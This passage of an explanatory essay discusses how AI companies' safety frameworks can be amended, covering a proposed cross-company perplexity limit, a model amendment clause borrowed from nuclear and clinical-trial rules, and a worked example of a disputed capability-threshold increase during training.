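Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers gave the grades, based largely on public documents. The institute also sent the companies a survey, which xAI did not answer. Anthropic received the highest grade for its framework five months after it dropped its general duty to pause. That may be fair, because the new policy also added Risk Reports and the grades compare companies. But readers can learn little from a grade for the current text about how easily the company could change it.

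### Limits shared between companies

On 30 November 2026, the day Anthropic announced its slowdown, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits that would apply to several companies. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the proposal would have AI developers agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing a limit. The limits would change over time.

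They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, an idea that comes from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower scores, so a limit would be a score that no company may go below without the agreed safeguards.

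Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit based on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at difficult tasks without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A company at the limit could therefore keep increasing its models' abilities.

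Limits that evolve need their own revision clause. If each company could move the limit for itself, the agreement would add little to the existing frameworks. A majority vote would be risky when most members were close to the limit and wanted to exceed it. Requiring unanimity would protect the limit better, but a company that had fallen behind could hold back the leaders by refusing every increase. It could also block a stricter limit that the others thought urgent.

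The principle from clinical trials suggests different rules for tightening and loosening a limit. A few members could tighten it temporarily, but loosening it would require approval from a body with no stake in the AI race. That body would also have to control how models are measured against the limit. A perplexity score depends on the text the model has to predict, so whoever chooses the text can loosen the limit without changing the number. The text would also have to stay secret, or companies could train their models on it.

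### A model clause

As an illustration, the table combines rules from nuclear power, clinical trials and AI practice into one clause for a single company. None of the sources proposes the whole clause.

| Element | Rule | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | A change is major if it could increase risk, weaken a commitment or make a test less cautious. The proposer explains the classification in writing, and a reviewer outside management must agree before the company treats a change as minor | Nuclear criteria and written evaluation in the eCFR. Second opinion on "minor" from OHRP |
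| Redline | The company publishes every altered word, with its reasons | Anthropic's practice for some versions, and the changelog rule in the EU's code of practice |
| Evidence | The company runs the old and new tests on the same models, and independent experts review the results | Same-method rule described by the NRC. Expert review from Alaga and colleagues |
| Recorded dissent | Employees and advisers can object in writing. The approving body receives the objections with the proposal and answers them in writing | Extends OpenAI's 2023 rule that a proposal must summarise the evidence for and against |
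| Independent approval | A body outside management must approve every major change. Management may drop a change but not adopt it alone | Ethics-board rules in the eCFR |
| Notice | The public has 30 days to comment before the decision. The company cannot shorten this period by applying late | Licence amendments, from FindLaw |
| Old threshold | It applies until the new one has approval | Ethics-board rules in the eCFR |
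| Urgent tightening | The company may act at once and must report within 14 business days | University of Wisconsin–Madison IRB |
| Changes to this clause | Always major | No direct source. Without this rule, management could remove the others first |

### Raising a threshold during training

Suppose a company's framework requires strong protection against theft once a model solves 50 of 100 laboratory-planning tasks. Without that protection, the company must stop training the model. On day 0, a model in training solves 46 tasks. The company expects it to reach 50 on day 21 and to finish at about 55, but the protection will take another six months. Management proposes raising the threshold to 60 because it has found the answers to 12 of the tasks in standard textbooks.

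Management classifies the change as a minor correction to a faulty test. The outside reviewer disagrees because a higher threshold would let the company train more capable models without the protection. The change is therefore major and goes through the full procedure.

On day 5 the company publishes the redline and its reason for the change, and the 30-day comment period begins. The redline shows the change from 50 to 60. It would also show if the drafters had changed any "must" to "should".

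The evidence shows that the model in training solves all 12 textbook tasks and 34 of the 88 harder ones. A model that solves every textbook task needs to solve 38 of the harder tasks to reach the old threshold and 48 to reach the proposed one. Management argues that the textbook tasks never indicated danger, so a model should have to solve about a dozen more of the harder tasks before it counts as dangerous.

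Whether that is right depends on how the company arrived at 50. If its experts judged that a model able to do 50 difficult tasks would be dangerous, management has a good case, because 12 of the tasks turned out to be easy. But the company may have chosen 50 because an earlier model with that score gave novices dangerous help in a trial. That model could presumably answer the textbook questions too, and it was still dangerous. In that case, the discovery is a reason to replace the 12 tasks but not to raise the threshold.

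A security engineer objects in writing, citing records of such a trial and noting that management had no complaint about the tasks until the protection fell behind schedule. The timing of the complaint does not prove that the proposal is wrong, but it gives the approving body a reason to check the records itself.

Management also asks to skip the rest of the comment period because a pause in training would be expensive. The clause does not allow this. The company could have forecast the model's progress and proposed the change a month earlier. Even the NRC's emergency procedure would not cover a change that significantly reduced a safety margin.

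On day 21 the model reaches 50 tasks. The old threshold still applies, so the company pauses the training run. On day 45 the approving body finds that the trial supports the original threshold. It rejects the increase to 60, but lets the company remove the textbook tasks and set the threshold at 38 of the remaining 88. The new test is better and just as strict. Training stays paused until the protection is ready.

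Under California's law alone, the company could have raised the threshold on day 20, continued training on day 21 and published its reasons on day 50.

### The costs

Even if the approving body had accepted the increase, the company would have lost 24 days of training. At an invented cost of $2 million a day for idle hardware, the loss would be $48 million, less whatever the company could earn by using the hardware for something else. The company could avoid this loss by proposing changes early, and 24 days is shorter than the delay of at least six weeks that Anthropic chose in November 2026. But a competitor without such a clause could use the time to catch up, and a company that expects long reviews may write vaguer thresholds to begin with. Strict control of amendments could also increase the pressure to find that a model has not crossed a threshold, a distortion that Karnofsky described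 at Anthropic.

The procedure would also take up experts' time, and few people are both qualified to judge a biology threshold and independent of the companies. Quick review of minor changes would limit the burden, as would advance approval of a process for replacing tests, similar to the NRC's proposal for new methods of analysis.

Public notice would reveal sensitive information. Competitors would learn from the announcement on day 5 that the company has a model close to the threshold, and thieves could learn that the model is valuable and that its protection is six months away. The company could limit the public notice to the redline and a general reason, and give the scores, the security schedule and the trial records only to the approving body and to experts bound to secrecy. Outsiders could then judge whether the stated reason made sense, but they would have to trust the approving body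 to check whether it was true.
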